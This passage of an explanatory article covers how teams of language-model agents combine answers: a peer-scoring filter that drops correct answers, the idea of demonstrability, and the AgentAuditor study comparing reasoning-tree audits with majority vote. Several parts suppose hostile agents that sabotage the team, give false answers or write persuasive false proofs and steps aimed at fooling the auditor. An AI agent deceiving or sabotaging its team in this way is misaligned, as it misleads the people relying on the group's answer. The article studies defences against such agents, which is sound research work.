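The filter may remove good answers even when no agent is hostile. Suppose a weak member of a team of seven is wrong but scores its own answer at 0.9, and gives 0.8 to the wrong answers of two other members. The other four members are strong and all have the correct answer, but their calculation is unfamiliar to the weak member, which scores their versions 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. With *F* = 3, it drops the three correct answers it scored 0.5, leaving one correct answer at 0.6 and the two wrong ones at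 0.8. Lee and colleagues identify this kind of overconfidence as a key way their method could fail.

Group psychologists describe the missing condition as demonstrability. A problem is demonstrable if a member who has the right answer can prove it to the others. They usually list four requirements:

1. The members agree on the rules for deciding what is correct, such as those of arithmetic.
2. The group has enough information to find the answer.
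3. Members who don't have the answer know enough to recognise it when someone proposes it.
4. The member who has it is able and willing to explain it, and has the time to do so.

If a problem meets all four requirements, the group can be right whenever at least one member is. The earlier team of five would then be right 99.7% of the time, since all five are wrong only 0.1 × 0.4⁴ = 0.26% of the time. The best weighted vote with an honest expert is right only 90% of the time. If the expert is hostile, the team that can check solutions would still be right 97.4% of the time, and a weighted vote can beat that only if the team knows to reverse the expert's answers. A team whose members can reliably check a solution doesn't have to choose between using expertise and resisting sabotage, because it can accept a correct solution from anyone.

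Many tasks don't meet the third requirement. The Moon task is one of them, which may help explain why teams compromised even when they knew who the expert was. A mathematical proof is easier to check, but a weak model may not be able to follow it.

If a member is hostile, the others have to reject a false proof as well as recognise a true one, and a well-written false proof may be harder to judge than an honest mistake.

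### Auditing reasons instead of counting votes

A team can make checking easier by comparing only the steps on which its members disagree. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentAuditor, a system built for this purpose. It divides each agent's reasoning into short steps and merges similar steps into a tree, which branches where the agents disagree.

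At each split, a language model acting as an auditor receives the steps that led there and the next few steps on each branch. It chooses the branch with the better reasoning, based on factual accuracy, logic and whether the branch introduces unsupported assumptions. In one example about ordering pizza, the auditor rejected a branch that mixed up the quantities for different sizes and another that counted a person the question had not included. This left the correct answer, which only a minority of agents had given.

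Language models tend to favour the more popular branch even when its reasoning is weaker. Yang and colleagues therefore trained the auditor on pairs of correct and incorrect branches in which the more popular branch was not reliably the correct one.

They separately measured how often each method found the right answer when only a minority had it and how often it kept the right answer when the majority had it.

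| Method | Word problems: minority right | Word problems: majority right | AMC: minority right | AMC: majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Judge that reads the full solutions | 7% | 90% | 73% | 83% |
| Model that solves the problem again | 35% | 77% | 4% | 75% |
| AgentAuditor | 65% | 97% | 82% | 92% |

(AMC is a set of problems from American mathematics competitions. The first and third columns include only cases where the majority was wrong.)

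Yang and colleagues divided the cases by whether the majority was right, so majority voting necessarily scores 0% on one group and 100% on the other. On the word problems, the auditor recovered 65% of correct minority answers and discarded about 3% of correct majority answers. It therefore improves on voting if there is at least one case in which a minority is right for every 24 in which the majority is right. On AMC, where it discarded 8% of correct majority answers, the threshold is about one for every ten.

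Such cases were common enough that the system improved accuracy by about three percentage points on average across four ways of organising a team and four benchmarks. It also processed 45% less text than a judge that read every solution in full. The accuracy gain was much smaller for stronger models. With Qwen2.5-7B, which already solved over 90% of the word problems, it was less than one point.

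These results show that a team can recover expertise that a vote discards, without knowing in advance who the expert is. But the team now depends on the auditor, whose choice can override any number of members. The tests compared honest agents that had made mistakes and included no saboteurs writing false steps to appeal to the auditor, so they don't show how much protection the auditor would provide. The auditor also can't find an answer that no agent has given, and if all the agents make the same mistake, the tree has no split where the auditor could catch it.
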